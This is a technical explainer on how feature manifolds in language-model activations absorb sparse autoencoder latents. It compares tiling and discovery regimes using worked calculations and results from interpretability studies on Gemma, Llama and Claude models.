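| 1 million | 893,000 | 107,000 | 11% |
| 100 million | 96.7 million | 3.3 million | 3.3% |

The paper's text specifies only that β is much smaller than α in this simulation, so β = 0.1 is an assumption. The number of features learned isn't very sensitive to it. At 100 million latents, that number rounds to 3 million for any β between about 0.03 and 0.1, and rises to 6.9 million at β = 0.2. With β = 1, in the discovery regime, the manifold takes only about 1 million latents and the other 99 million each learn a feature.

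The manifold takes up most of the dictionary only once the SAE is wide enough. It holds half the dictionary when n = m, which happens at m = β^(-1/(α−β)). The width at that point is about 630 for β = 0.1 and about 17 million for β = 0.45, which is closer to α. Experiments on small SAEs could therefore miss a problem that appears at larger widths, even when the exponents put them in the tiling regime.

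How common the manifold is matters just as much. If it were the tenth most common feature instead of the first, the right side of the formula for n would contain m/10 in place of m. At 100 million latents and β = 0.1, the manifold would then take 73 million latents and leave 27 million for discrete features. A manifold of rank 1,000 would take fewer than 1 million. In all these cases, the share left for discrete features tends to zero as N grows, but at the widths people train, a rare manifold takes few latents from them.

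The loss curve would show almost no sign that extra latents were going to the manifold instead of new features. In the example where the manifold ranks first, the manifold's loss is 99 percent of the total at 100 million latents, excluding the sparsity floor. The slope between 1 million and 100 million latents is about 0.105, close to β. If we forced the SAE to put 50 million latents on the manifold and 50 million on discrete features, it would find 15 times as many features, and its loss would be only about 6 percent higher.

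These numbers hold only if the manifold's loss keeps falling as a power law until nearly 97 million latents cover it. If the loss stopped falling after 10,000 latents, the manifold would take no more than that, and almost the whole dictionary would go to discrete features. Whether a manifold can absorb so many latents depends on its shape.

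## How does a manifold's shape decide how many latents it absorbs?

Shape matters through the per-feature loss curve, L(n), which for a circle is simple enough to work out directly.

### The circle

Suppose n latents have decoder directions of length 1, evenly spaced around the unit circle. Every point lies between two neighbouring directions, and a combination of those two latents reconstructs it exactly. If the directions are an angle θ = 2π/n apart and the point is an angle φ from one of them, the two latents need the values

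sin(θ − φ)/sin θ and sin φ/sin θ

The L1 cost is their sum, cos(φ − θ/2)/cos(θ/2). It equals 1 when the point lies exactly on a decoder direction and is highest halfway between two. The average over the circle is

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

No point can cost less than 1, so the floor is λ. With λ = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Latents on the circle (n) | Average L1 cost | Loss | Loss above floor |
|---|---|---|---|
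| 4 | 1.273 | 0.1273 | 0.0273 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.1055 | 0.0055 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.1006 | 0.0006 |

This calculation and those that build on it are not from Michaud and colleagues, who measured the circle's curve but didn't derive it. The calculations leave out the slight gain from shrinking the latents' values and assume an ideal encoder. A ReLU latent's value rises and falls smoothly around the circle, and with more than four latents it can only approximate the values above.

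Going from 8 latents to 24 on the circle lowers the loss by only 0.0049, or about 0.0003 per latent, but this can still be the best use of those latents. The first latent on a discrete feature lowers the average loss by 0.9 times the feature's frequency, so adding latents to the circle lowers the loss more once the remaining discrete features are about 3,000 times rarer than the circle. If the circle is the most common feature and α = 0.5, features that rare begin near rank 200. Any dictionary with more than a few hundred latents should therefore tile the circle fairly finely.

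But the circle absorbs relatively few latents. For large n, the loss above the floor is about λπ²/(3n²), so tripling the number of latents cuts it to a ninth. In a dictionary of 100 million latents where all other features are discrete, the circle would hold about 9,000 of them.

A penalty that counts active latents rewards tiling more than an L1 penalty does. Exact reconstruction has a loss of 2λ at almost every point, however close together the latents are. Using a single latent has a loss of λ plus a squared error that shrinks as the tiles get smaller. With λ = 0.1 and whichever option gives the lower loss at each point, going from 8 latents to 24 lowers the loss by 0.040, about eight times as much as under the L1 penalty. Those 16 extra latents then lower the expected loss more on the circle than they would on separate features only about 360 times rarer than it. The loss above the floor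 still falls as n^-2, so the circle's share of the dictionary still tends to zero as the dictionary widens.

### Surfaces of higher dimension

The L1 penalty has a geometric meaning that holds for spheres of any dimension. The tips of the decoder directions form the corners of a polytope, the general version of a polygon. The lowest penalty for reconstructing a point exactly is the factor by which we would have to enlarge the polytope for its surface to reach that point. The loss curve therefore depends on how closely a polytope with n corners can fit the sphere.

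If neighbouring corners are a distance s apart, the flat faces lie below the curved surface by an amount proportional to s². Spreading n corners over a surface of intrinsic dimension d makes s proportional to n^(-1/d). The loss above the floor then falls roughly as

n^(-2/d)

*From Circles to Convex Bodies* (2025) gives the same exponent for approximating any smooth, strictly convex body in D dimensions. The error, measured by volume, falls as N^(-2/(D−1)), where D − 1 is the intrinsic dimension of the body's surface.

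The exponent is half the 4/d that Sharma and Kaplan derived for piecewise linear fits, because the L1 penalty isn't squared.

With β = 2/d, the tiling regime requires 2/d to be less than α, which means

d > 2/α

If α = 0.5, manifolds with more than four intrinsic dimensions can absorb most of a dictionary's latents. If α = 1, manifolds with more than two intrinsic dimensions can. A circle could do so only if α were greater than 2.

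The manifolds on which extra latents help least absorb the most latents in the long run, because their gains run out most slowly. Cutting the loss above the floor to a quarter of its value takes twice as many latents for a circle, four times as many for an ordinary sphere, and 64 times as many for a surface with d = 6. Extra latents soon bring almost no gain on the circle, but they still bring small gains on the six-dimensional surface after it has absorbed thousands.

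The rule may not hold for every manifold at the widths people can train. The bounds for convex bodies in *Dual volume approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (2026) apply only when the number of corners, N, is at least (CD)^((D−1)/2), where C is a constant. If C were 1, the threshold would be 343 corners in seven dimensions but about 2 trillion in twenty. For a manifold that needs twenty dimensions, the curve could therefore differ considerably from n^(-2/d) over any realistic range of widths. Real encoders could also approach the floor more slowly than ideal ones, which would lower β and let manifolds of somewhat lower dimension dominate.

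### Experiments on hollow spheres

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one synthetic manifold at a time, including hollow hyperspheres of radius 1. Each SAE trained for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points, about 25 million points in total. One set of SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1.

A second set used JumpReLU and a penalty based on tanh(0.1z), where z is a latent's value. For values near 1, tanh(0.1z) is almost exactly 0.1z, so the penalty was close to the L1 penalty in the first set. The second set therefore tests the change in encoder more than the change in penalty.

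The higher-dimensional hollow spheres absorbed at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. Michaud and colleagues estimate β as roughly 0.05, the slope of the ReLU curves between 100 and 10,000 latents for dimensions 6 to 8.

The exponent of 0.05 is the slope of the total loss, including the floor. For the part above the floor, the n^(-2/d) rule predicts exponents of about 0.3 to 0.4, if "dimension" means that of the space containing the sphere. If the exponent for that part were 0.05, widening the dictionary would be a poor way to find new features, because D(N) would grow only as N^0.7 with α = 0.5.

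The two numbers are compatible. Take a hollow sphere in seven dimensions, so that d = 6 and the predicted exponent is 1/3. Suppose that the loss with 100 latents is 36 percent above a floor of 0.1:

| Latents on the sphere | Loss above floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0355 | 0.1355 |
| 1,000 | 0.0165 | 0.1165 |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.1077 |

The total loss has a slope of 0.05 from the first row to the last. The 36 percent is an assumption chosen to give that slope, so the example shows only that the exponent above the floor could be this high. Plotting the whole curve would help to distinguish this case from a true power law with an exponent of 0.05, which would be a straight line on logarithmic axes. In this example, the slope drops from 0.066 in the first tenfold increase to 0.034 in the second.

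The same distortion occurs in SAEs trained on language models. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted curves for three layers of Gemma 2 2B with and without a floor. The exponents ranged from 0.38 to 0.40 with a floor and from 0.12 to 0.23 without one.

The choice between tiling and discovery depends on the exponent of the loss above the floor, because the best allocation depends on how much one more latent would lower the loss in each place. Adding a latent doesn't change the floor, so the floor doesn't affect the choice.

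The difference can be large. Suppose the seven-dimensional sphere is the most common feature, all the others are discrete, α = 0.5 and the dictionary has 100 million latents. If the sphere's loss follows the curve in the table, with an exponent of 1/3, the SAE finds about 47 million discrete features. If the loss instead falls toward zero with an exponent of 0.05, starting from the same value at 100 latents, the SAE finds about 8 million. Both exponents are below 0.5, so the sphere is in the tiling regime in both cases, but at this width the damage is much smaller with the higher exponent.

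### Bent surfaces and TopK

Hollow spheres are a special case, and a TopK SAE has no L1 penalty for tiling to reduce. Zaher and colleagues tested whether dimension still matters for other shapes when the SAE uses TopK. They made 150 synthetic manifolds in a 128-dimensional space by bending flat patches of 4 to 16 dimensions, varying dimension and bending independently. They then trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at five widths from 256 to 4,096.

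Dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, compared with 9 percent for the amount of bending. Bending better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51 percent of the variation compared with 23 percent for dimension. The SAEs almost perfectly reconstructed the 13 patches that were completely flat.

The flat patches show that high dimension alone doesn't make a manifold absorb latents. With 32 active latents, an SAE can span a flat patch of up to 16 dimensions, which leaves almost nothing for further latents to improve. A curved surface bends out of the flat space that the active latents span.

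Zaher and colleagues therefore left manifolds with six or fewer dimensions out of these regressions. To a first approximation, a surface of dimension d can bend into at most d(d+1)/2 extra directions. Including the surface's own dimensions, the total is 27 directions for d = 6, which 32 active latents can cover, but 35 for d = 7. So the number of latents a manifold absorbs also depends on how many can be active at once.

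These results support the link between dimension and slope for a second type of SAE. They don't confirm the value 2/d, which comes from the L1 penalty. The fits used to estimate the slopes also don't include a floor.

### When intensity varies

When Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, for both ReLU and JumpReLU. The SAEs had probably learned a basis for the space, with one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative, since a latent's value can't be negative. A ten-dimensional manifold would then take about 20 latents, even in a wider dictionary.

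This case is probably more realistic, because features usually vary in intensity. In a July 2024 note, Anthropic's Chris Olah argued that a linear representation should express intensity by scaling. Each point on a feature manifold then becomes a ray from the origin, and the whole manifold contracts to zero as the feature gets weaker. A circle of weekdays would fill out into a disc. Michaud and colleagues note that Engels and colleagues saw this radial variation in real language models.

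The SAE probably fails to tile here because of its encoder, since tiling would still give a lower loss. A point at norm 2 adds twice as much to the loss as one at norm 1 under either arrangement, so with an ideal encoder, tiling would reduce the loss by the same proportion as before. The explanation below is an inference from the encoder's formula, and the experiments did not test it.

A ReLU latent is active when w·x + b is greater than zero. To respond only to a narrow arc of the unit circle, it needs a negative bias b, which acts as a firing threshold. That threshold gives the intended arc width at only one radius. A latent that fires within 15 degrees of its direction at norm 1 will fire within 61 degrees at norm 2, and won't fire at all below norm 0.97.

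In general, if a latent is to respond at every norm from r_min to r_max, then at the highest norm it must fire over an angle of at least

arccos(r_min / r_max)

on either side of its direction. For norms between 0.5 and 2, this is about 76 degrees. A latent with no threshold fires within 90 degrees at every norm, so hardly any narrowing is possible. And latents without thresholds gain nothing from greater numbers. Evenly spaced around the unit circle, they have an average L1 cost of 1.273 whether there are 4 of them or 400.

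JumpReLU also has a fixed threshold, which is consistent with its similar plateau. TopK has no such threshold. If the biases are small, doubling the length of x doubles every latent's input without changing their ranking, so the same latents stay active at every intensity. A TopK SAE might therefore still be able to tile a manifold whose intensity varies.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* offers some indirect support. It maps which latent responds most strongly at each position around the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. TopK SAEs divided this space by angle, while L1 SAEs separated the regions linearly. The paper also reports training TopK SAEs on mixtures of 48 synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Small groups of latents spanned whole manifolds best when about four latents could be active at once. When fewer could be active, different latents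 covered different pieces of a manifold, and when many more could, the manifolds spread over redundant latents. Neither experiment measures L(n) for a TopK SAE on data with varying norms, which would show whether the plateau survives.

Michaud and colleagues say the plateau is probably the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds cause pathological scaling. If real features also show this plateau, β is effectively infinite, and SAEs are in the discovery regime no matter how common manifolds are.

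The argument depends on how much intensity actually varies. The experiments compared no variation with a fourfold range, but the formula above suggests that small variation would still allow a good deal of tiling. If norms varied by only 5 percent in either direction, a latent could respond at every norm while firing only within about 25 degrees. Training may also have failed to find a better arrangement for widely varying norms.

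### Curves that ripple through many dimensions

A manifold can have a low intrinsic dimension and still curve through many dimensions of activation space. Michaud and colleagues raise this case but say they are unsure how it would affect scaling. The idea goes back to Anthropic's July 2024 note. Nearby points on a manifold have nearly parallel activation vectors, but the model may need to distinguish them. Bending the manifold into extra dimensions moves them further apart.

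*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found a rippling curve of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text of fixed width, the model tracks how many characters the current line contains. The count is a single quantity, so the manifold has d = 1, but the curve twists through about six dimensions, which capture 95 percent of the variance between the average activations for different counts.

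For an L1 SAE with many latents, ripples should increase the number of latents that a curve absorbs. If a curve of length ℓ lies on the unit sphere, a calculation like the one for the circle gives a loss above the floor of about λℓ²/(12n²). Ripples increase ℓ but don't change the exponent, so the loss still falls as n^-2. At the best allocation, a curve ten times as long would absorb about 4.6 times as many latents.

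This holds only when each tile is shorter than a ripple. With too few latents for that, a curve that winds densely through a region of space resembles a solid object with more dimensions, and its loss may fall more slowly. Gurnee and colleagues observed in a simulation that such a curve gets closer to a space-filling curve as more points are packed onto it and each point is similar to a smaller share of the others. A manifold with very fine ripples could therefore behave like a high-dimensional one at every width people train.

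The character-count curve absorbed few latents. Gurnee and colleagues studied it with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works on several layers at once, and only ten of its 10 million latents represented the count. These ten tiled the curve. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three were active at a time, and combining them gave a good reconstruction of all 150 counts.

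Dictionaries of other sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the pathological behaviour doesn't occur here, and suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiles. Noise may be another reason, since their probes for the character count had a root-mean-square error of about five characters, and tiles much narrower than that would mostly be fitting noise.

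The number of latents was close to two per dimension, but each latent covered only part of the curve, so the latents did not form the basis solution from the synthetic experiments. This fits the threshold explanation, since Gurnee and colleagues report that different positions on the curve have similar norms.

They did find some splitting. Three latents covered the same stretch, from about 20 to 45 characters, but one was active for lines of any width, another was more active for wide lines, and the third was more active near the line's limit. Sharma and Kaplan had described a similar possibility for neural networks in general. A data manifold may be thin in some directions, like a pancake, so that only a model with very large capacity can divide it along those directions. If the three latents reflect such a thin direction, the dimension that matters for L(n) may increase as dictionaries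 get wider, and a manifold that looks like a harmless curve in a small dictionary could absorb many more latents in a larger one.

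## Do real sparse autoencoders spend their latents on manifolds?

In the allocation model, the answer depends on whether α or β is smaller, and neither is easy to measure in a real network. Measuring α directly would require a list of the network's features and their frequencies, which is what SAEs are supposed to provide. The available estimates come from the latents of trained SAEs and from the scaling laws of language models.

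### Firing frequencies

Michaud and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often they fire and measured the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. They write that these slopes would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

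That doesn't follow from their own definition. They define α by p_i ∝ i^-(1+α), so the slope is −(1 + α), and the two measurements give

α = 0.74 − 1 = −0.26 and α = 0.57 − 1 = −0.43

An α of 0.5 would need a slope of −1.5, at which frequency falls by a factor of 1,000 between ranks 100 and 10,000. At the measured slopes, it falls by factors of only about 30 and 14.

A negative α can't hold for an endless list of features. The frequencies would add up to infinity, so the average input would contain infinitely many features, and the law that loss falls as N^-α would make no sense. Either the slope gets steeper beyond the ranks that Michaud and colleagues measured, or the list ends. If the list ended at M features and the slope were −0.74, the loss from uncovered discrete features would be proportional to M^0.26 − N^0.26, which bends downward on logarithmic axes instead of staying straight.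 So even if latents did match features, these slopes would describe only the upper part of the list, but the scaling law depends on the tail.

The conclusion also depends on the sign of α. If the negative α is taken literally, it is smaller than any positive β, so SAEs are in the discovery regime whatever shape the manifolds have. If α is instead 0.5 to 0.7, SAEs are in the tiling regime when β is near 0.05.

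Negative values of α aren't a general property of SAEs. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports a similar ranking for an SAE on an image model, with exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 across seven datasets, which would make α 0.20 to 1.32. But its frequencies are the share of images in which a latent fires at least once, regardless of how many places it fires in, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those from Gemma Scope.

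### How tiling hides common features

All of these estimates assume one latent per feature. Tiling breaks that assumption and flattens the curve. A feature present on 10 percent of inputs would rank near the top if a single latent represented it. If 1,000 latents tile it and one fires at a time, each fires on about 0.01 percent of inputs. The feature then appears in the ranking as 1,000 entries much further down, next to latents for discrete features that are 1,000 times rarer.

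The two Gemma Scope slopes suggest that latents and features don't match. If both SAEs had found features in order of frequency, the wider one would have added rarer features at the end, and the frequencies at ranks 100 to 10,000 would be the same in both. They aren't the same, but a difference in sparsity between the SAEs could also explain this.

The estimate of α could be far off. In the earlier example of one very common manifold among discrete features, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the best allocation at a width of 16,384 assigns about 11,900 latents to the manifold and 4,500 to discrete features. (This calculation and the others below that combine the allocation model with firing rates or spacing are not from the cited papers.) Suppose that one tile fires at a time and all tiles are equally common. The first 500 or so ranks then belong to discrete features and have a slope of −1.5, followed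 by a flat stretch of 11,900 tiles. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency falls only about twelvefold, for an average slope of −0.53. That slope would give an estimate of −0.47 for α, when the true value is 0.5.

This example shows that slopes like the measured ones are compatible with a clearly positive α, but it doesn't reproduce the Gemma Scope data. Doubling the width makes the example's average slope steeper, about −0.70, while the measured slope was shallower in the wider SAE. The example would also produce an obvious plateau unless some tiles were much more common than others.

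The data do count against the more extreme case in which every feature is a manifold with these exponents. The most common manifold would then take up about a third of the 16,384 latents, and firing frequency would drop by less than a third between ranks 100 and 10,000. The measured drops were 14-fold and 30-fold. Differences in firing rate among a manifold's tiles could explain some of that, but hardly all of it if those rates are broadly similar.

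Besides tiling, Michaud and colleagues mention distortion from feature absorption, which lowers the firing rate of common latents, and from latents that represent combinations of features.

### Estimates from language models

Their other estimate, which they call "highly speculative", does not use latents. If features are the quanta of the quantization model, α should equal the exponent with which a language model's loss falls as the model grows. Published measurements of that exponent include 0.07 and 0.34.

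The two values are far apart, and neither has to equal α. In Brill's theory, a network's exponent is the smaller of α and the exponent for fitting a single data manifold. A measured value of 0.34 could therefore be the manifold exponent, in which case α would be higher, so this method gives at best a lower limit on α.

The estimates of β are no more settled. The synthetic loss curves gave 0.05 for hollow spheres with the floor included, the geometry suggests about 1/3 above the floor for a sphere in seven dimensions, and manifolds of varying intensity stopped absorbing latents early. Together, the candidates lead to every possible verdict:

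| Estimate of α | β = 0.05 | β = 1/3 | Early plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 to −0.26 (firing slopes, by the definition) | Discovery | Discovery | Discovery |
| 0.07 (language models) | Tiling, just | Discovery | Discovery |
| 0.34 (language models) | Tiling | On the boundary | Discovery |
| 0.5 to 0.7 (firing slopes, as published) | Tiling | Tiling | Discovery |

Only the last column doesn't depend on α. Knowing whether real manifolds plateau would therefore do more to answer the question than a better estimate of feature frequencies. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they know neither the true frequencies nor the geometry of real manifolds.

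### Near-identical neighbours

Another approach is to look for tiles in the decoder. If many latents share a low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions must be close together, so each should have a neighbour with a cosine similarity close to 1.

Michaud and colleagues checked this in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few had a nearly identical neighbour. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. When they examined these latents in an SAE with 262,000 latents, the neighbour in every case never activated on a dataset of more than 250 million tokens.

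A dead latent reconstructs nothing, so these pairs aren't tiling a manifold. But many of the live partners fire on single digits or single letters, and Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold there. Gemma Scope SAEs are trained with a penalty of λ for each active latent. If two latents become so similar that they fire on the same inputs, they incur a penalty of 2λ where one latent would incur λ, so training may have killed one of them.

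The results were different for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network. Michaud and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with 7,680 latents on one of its layers, and a meaningful fraction of the latents had very close neighbours. But these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty doesn't discourage. The penalty is the same for one latent with a value of 1 as for two identical latents with values of 0.5. The contrast with the language model may therefore come from the SAEs' different penalties rather than from how many manifolds each network contains.

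Some of the neighbouring latents could still be tiles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that Inception-v1's curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines in an image, all read from one continuous manifold. Comparing when two neighbouring latents fire would help to tell tiles from duplicates, since duplicates fire on the same inputs and tiles fire mostly on adjacent ones.

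The test has a bigger weakness in higher dimensions, where there is much more room. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees. If latents spread out evenly, this is roughly how many of them a manifold must hold before neighbours get that close:

| Manifold | Intrinsic dimension (d) | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 26 |
| Ordinary sphere | 2 | 240 |
| Sphere in seven dimensions | 6 | 700,000 |

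On the seven-dimensional sphere, 10,000 evenly spread latents would be about 29 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.88. The shortage of near-identical neighbours in Gemma Scope is therefore good evidence against thousands of latents crowding onto simple circles, but only weak evidence about high-dimensional surfaces, which should absorb the most latents.

Latents that share a property can point in nearly perpendicular directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives cosine similarities for a family of latents connected with words that begin with "a". The median over 231 pairs was 0.144 at a width of about 32,000 and 0.008 at about 131,000. One of these latents represents the Transformers franchise, so the family is probably a set of separate topics rather than a tiled manifold.

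### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, first locating manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B and then checking which latents represent them. To find a manifold, they wrote prompts that vary one property, such as temperature, age, colour or weekday, and collected the activations at layer 19. The activations formed smooth shapes, such as a circle for weekdays and a helix for years. Pushing an activation along one of these shapes also changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shapes.

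A manifold's embedding dimension is the number of dimensions in the flat space that contains it, two for a circle and three for a helix. Bhalla and colleagues compare it with the number of latents that represent the manifold:

| | Number of latents | What fires at each point | Relation between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the embedding dimension | The same small group everywhere | They fire together |
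| Shattering | Many more | One or a few latents, which change from place to place | They exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more | Overlapping groups that shift along the manifold | Mixed |

Capture corresponds to the basis solution from the synthetic experiments, and shattering and dilution are two kinds of tiling. Accurate reconstruction doesn't by itself guarantee capture, but Bhalla and colleagues prove that it does for an idealised encoder if the dictionary contains a basis for the manifold's subspace and no two decoder directions overlap too much. For an embedding dimension of k, the limit is a cosine of 1/(2k − 1), or 1/3 for a circle. A dictionary that tiles a circle with eight latents exceeds this limit because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.71.

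Their synthetic benchmark of 48 manifolds, with four present on every input, produced all three outcomes, depending on how many latents could be active at once. But it didn't test the competition between tiling and discovery, because the SAEs had 512 latents, about ten for each manifold, and all the manifolds were equally common, so there were no rarer features for the surplus latents to represent.

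The Llama experiments are closer to practice. Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of for each input, and Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested groups of increasing size. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs fall into the dilution category.

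Individual latents also covered limited regions. Goodfire describes one latent for cold weather at one end of the temperature manifold and another for extreme heat at the other end. The pattern for years was more complicated, as some latents carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and fired on every tenth year.

Part of the surplus may not come from tiling. A latent that fires on every year ending in 7 could represent a discrete feature of the written number. The weekday prompts also vary the time of day, so some extra latents may reconstruct the time. But latents with smooth, overlapping, local responses appeared in several SAE types, which is hard to explain without some tiling.

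### Grouping latents by when they fire

Finding tiles without knowing the manifold in advance requires a way to tell which latents belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, the top three for each of colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to separate the three groups. The two measures that worked best were based on firing patterns. One was how often one latent fires when another does, and the other was the couplings in an Ising model.

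Physicists developed the Ising model to describe magnets, in which each atom points up or down and influences its neighbours. Here each latent i has a state s_i, which is +1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model assigns a combination of states the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The numbers h_i account for how often each latent fires on its own. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. If two latents fire together only because both fire with a third, their coupling is zero even though they are correlated.

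Captured manifolds produce positive couplings and shattered ones produce negative couplings, so grouping latents by coupling strength regardless of sign can find both. On a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, this method recovered the temperature and colour manifolds and one for political bias. It also found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which represents degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

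These results weaken the neighbour test mainly for coarse tiling. With only three latents per manifold, decoder similarity is unlikely to reveal that the latents belong together, because three directions spaced evenly around a circle have pairwise cosines of −0.5. The test is still useful for fine tiling, since 1,000 latents can't fit on a circle without close neighbours. The comparison does show that a manifold can have several latents without any of them being close together, so a lack of close neighbours doesn't rule out tiling.

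Firing patterns, by contrast, become less informative as tiles get finer. If ten tiles divide a feature that is present on 10 percent of inputs, each fires on 1 percent. Two independent latents would then coincide on one input in 10,000, so it's easy to notice that two tiles never do. With 1,000 tiles, independent latents would coincide on only one input in 100 million. Even in 500 million tokens, each pair would be expected to coincide just five times, and many unrelated pairs would, by chance, never coincide. Adjacent tiles that overlap would be easier to link, but features split into the most tiles could be the hardest to recognise from mutual exclusion.

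### From tiling to the tiling regime

That real SAEs tile manifolds doesn't put them in the tiling regime. Common manifolds receive many latents in both regimes, but only in the tiling regime do they keep their share of the dictionary as it grows. In the discovery regime, the number of latents on a common manifold grows only as N^γ, with γ below 1. Assuming α = 0.5 in the discovery regime, the number of latents on one manifold should grow by these factors in wide dictionaries:

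| Case | Width × 2 | Width × 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling regime | 2.0 | 64 |
| Discovery regime, β = 1 | 1.7 | 23 |
| Discovery regime, β = 2 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Early plateau | 1.0 | 1 |

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs at only two widths, 32,768 and 65,536, and didn't track how the number of latents per manifold changed between them. Even if they had, growth by a factor of 2.0 would be hard to distinguish from growth by a factor of 1.7 when it's unclear exactly which latents belong to a manifold. A 64-fold range of widths would make the difference obvious unless α and β were very close.

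As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have made this count for known manifolds across a wide range of widths. Existing counts either cover whole dictionaries or follow single concepts.

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared seven Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. The number of latents that fired on more than 0.01 percent of tokens rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the width rose 64-fold. These counts don't show whether the extra latents are tiles or represent features that occur more than once in 10,000 tokens but had no latent in the narrower SAEs. The threshold also excludes the finest tiles. If more than 1,000 equally common tiles divide a feature that is active on 10 percent of tokens, each tile fires on less than 0.01 percent of tokens and none are counted. The count is also imprecise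 near the threshold, where a latent fires only about ten times in the 200 prompts of at most 512 tokens each.

An experiment on an image generator covers a 32-fold range for a single concept. *ELROND* (2026) describes SAEs trained only on gradients for the concept "monster", with 32 latents active at a time. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number in use rose from 1,497 to 9,228. One concept can evidently occupy thousands of latents. But these dictionaries had nothing else to represent, so latents on "monster" took nothing away from rarer features, and most of the added latents went unused. (A small test of a different kind of dictionary, in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), found that some synthetic manifolds split between two units at all three sizes tried.)

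The San Francisco example from Templeton and colleagues comes closest to the missing measurement among dictionaries that have to represent everything in a language model. Their SAE with 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco, the 4 million SAE had two, and the 34 million SAE had eleven. Growth in proportion to width would have given 34. The count instead grew roughly as width to the power 0.7, which would fit the discovery regime. The wider SAEs also found concepts missing from the smallest one, including a group of latents for earthquakes. Still, this is one hand-picked concept with very small counts, and nobody has shown that the model represents San Francisco as a manifold, so the eleven latents may stand for separate things about the city.

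The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a confirmed manifold. Gurnee and colleagues found that its tiling stays stable across dictionary sizes, which looks like an early plateau. But the allocation model already predicts that one-dimensional manifolds take few latents, so the same measurement on a manifold with six or more dimensions would be much more informative.

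## Can dictionary width tell us how many features a network has?

The experimenter chooses an SAE's width before training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this width from the unknown number of features in the network. Both can differ from the number of live latents, meaning those that fire at least occasionally, and from the discovery count, D(N). A dictionary can have far fewer live latents than its width, far fewer distinct features than live latents, and still miss most of the features in the network.

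### Live latents

The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 show how far apart the first two counts can be:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Dictionary width grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only 11-fold, roughly as width to the power 0.7. Some tiling examples give a similar exponent for D(N). The similarity is a coincidence, because a dead latent covers neither a manifold nor a rare feature.

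Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. This rule may also exclude some useful latents. For example, a latent that fires on average once per 12 million tokens has a 43 percent chance of not firing in the sample.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter rule, requiring at least 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the small language model Pythia-70M from several random starting points (seeds). They called a latent stable if both other runs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

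| Active latents per input (k) | Live latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7,970 | 5,260 |
| 128 | 7,320 | 4,560 |
| 256 | 1,750 | 280 |

All three rows used the same network, layer and width, so the number of features in the network can't have changed. But the count of live or stable latents depends heavily on the sparsity setting.

### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Templeton and colleagues also checked which concepts had latents in their dictionaries. They gave Claude a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them.

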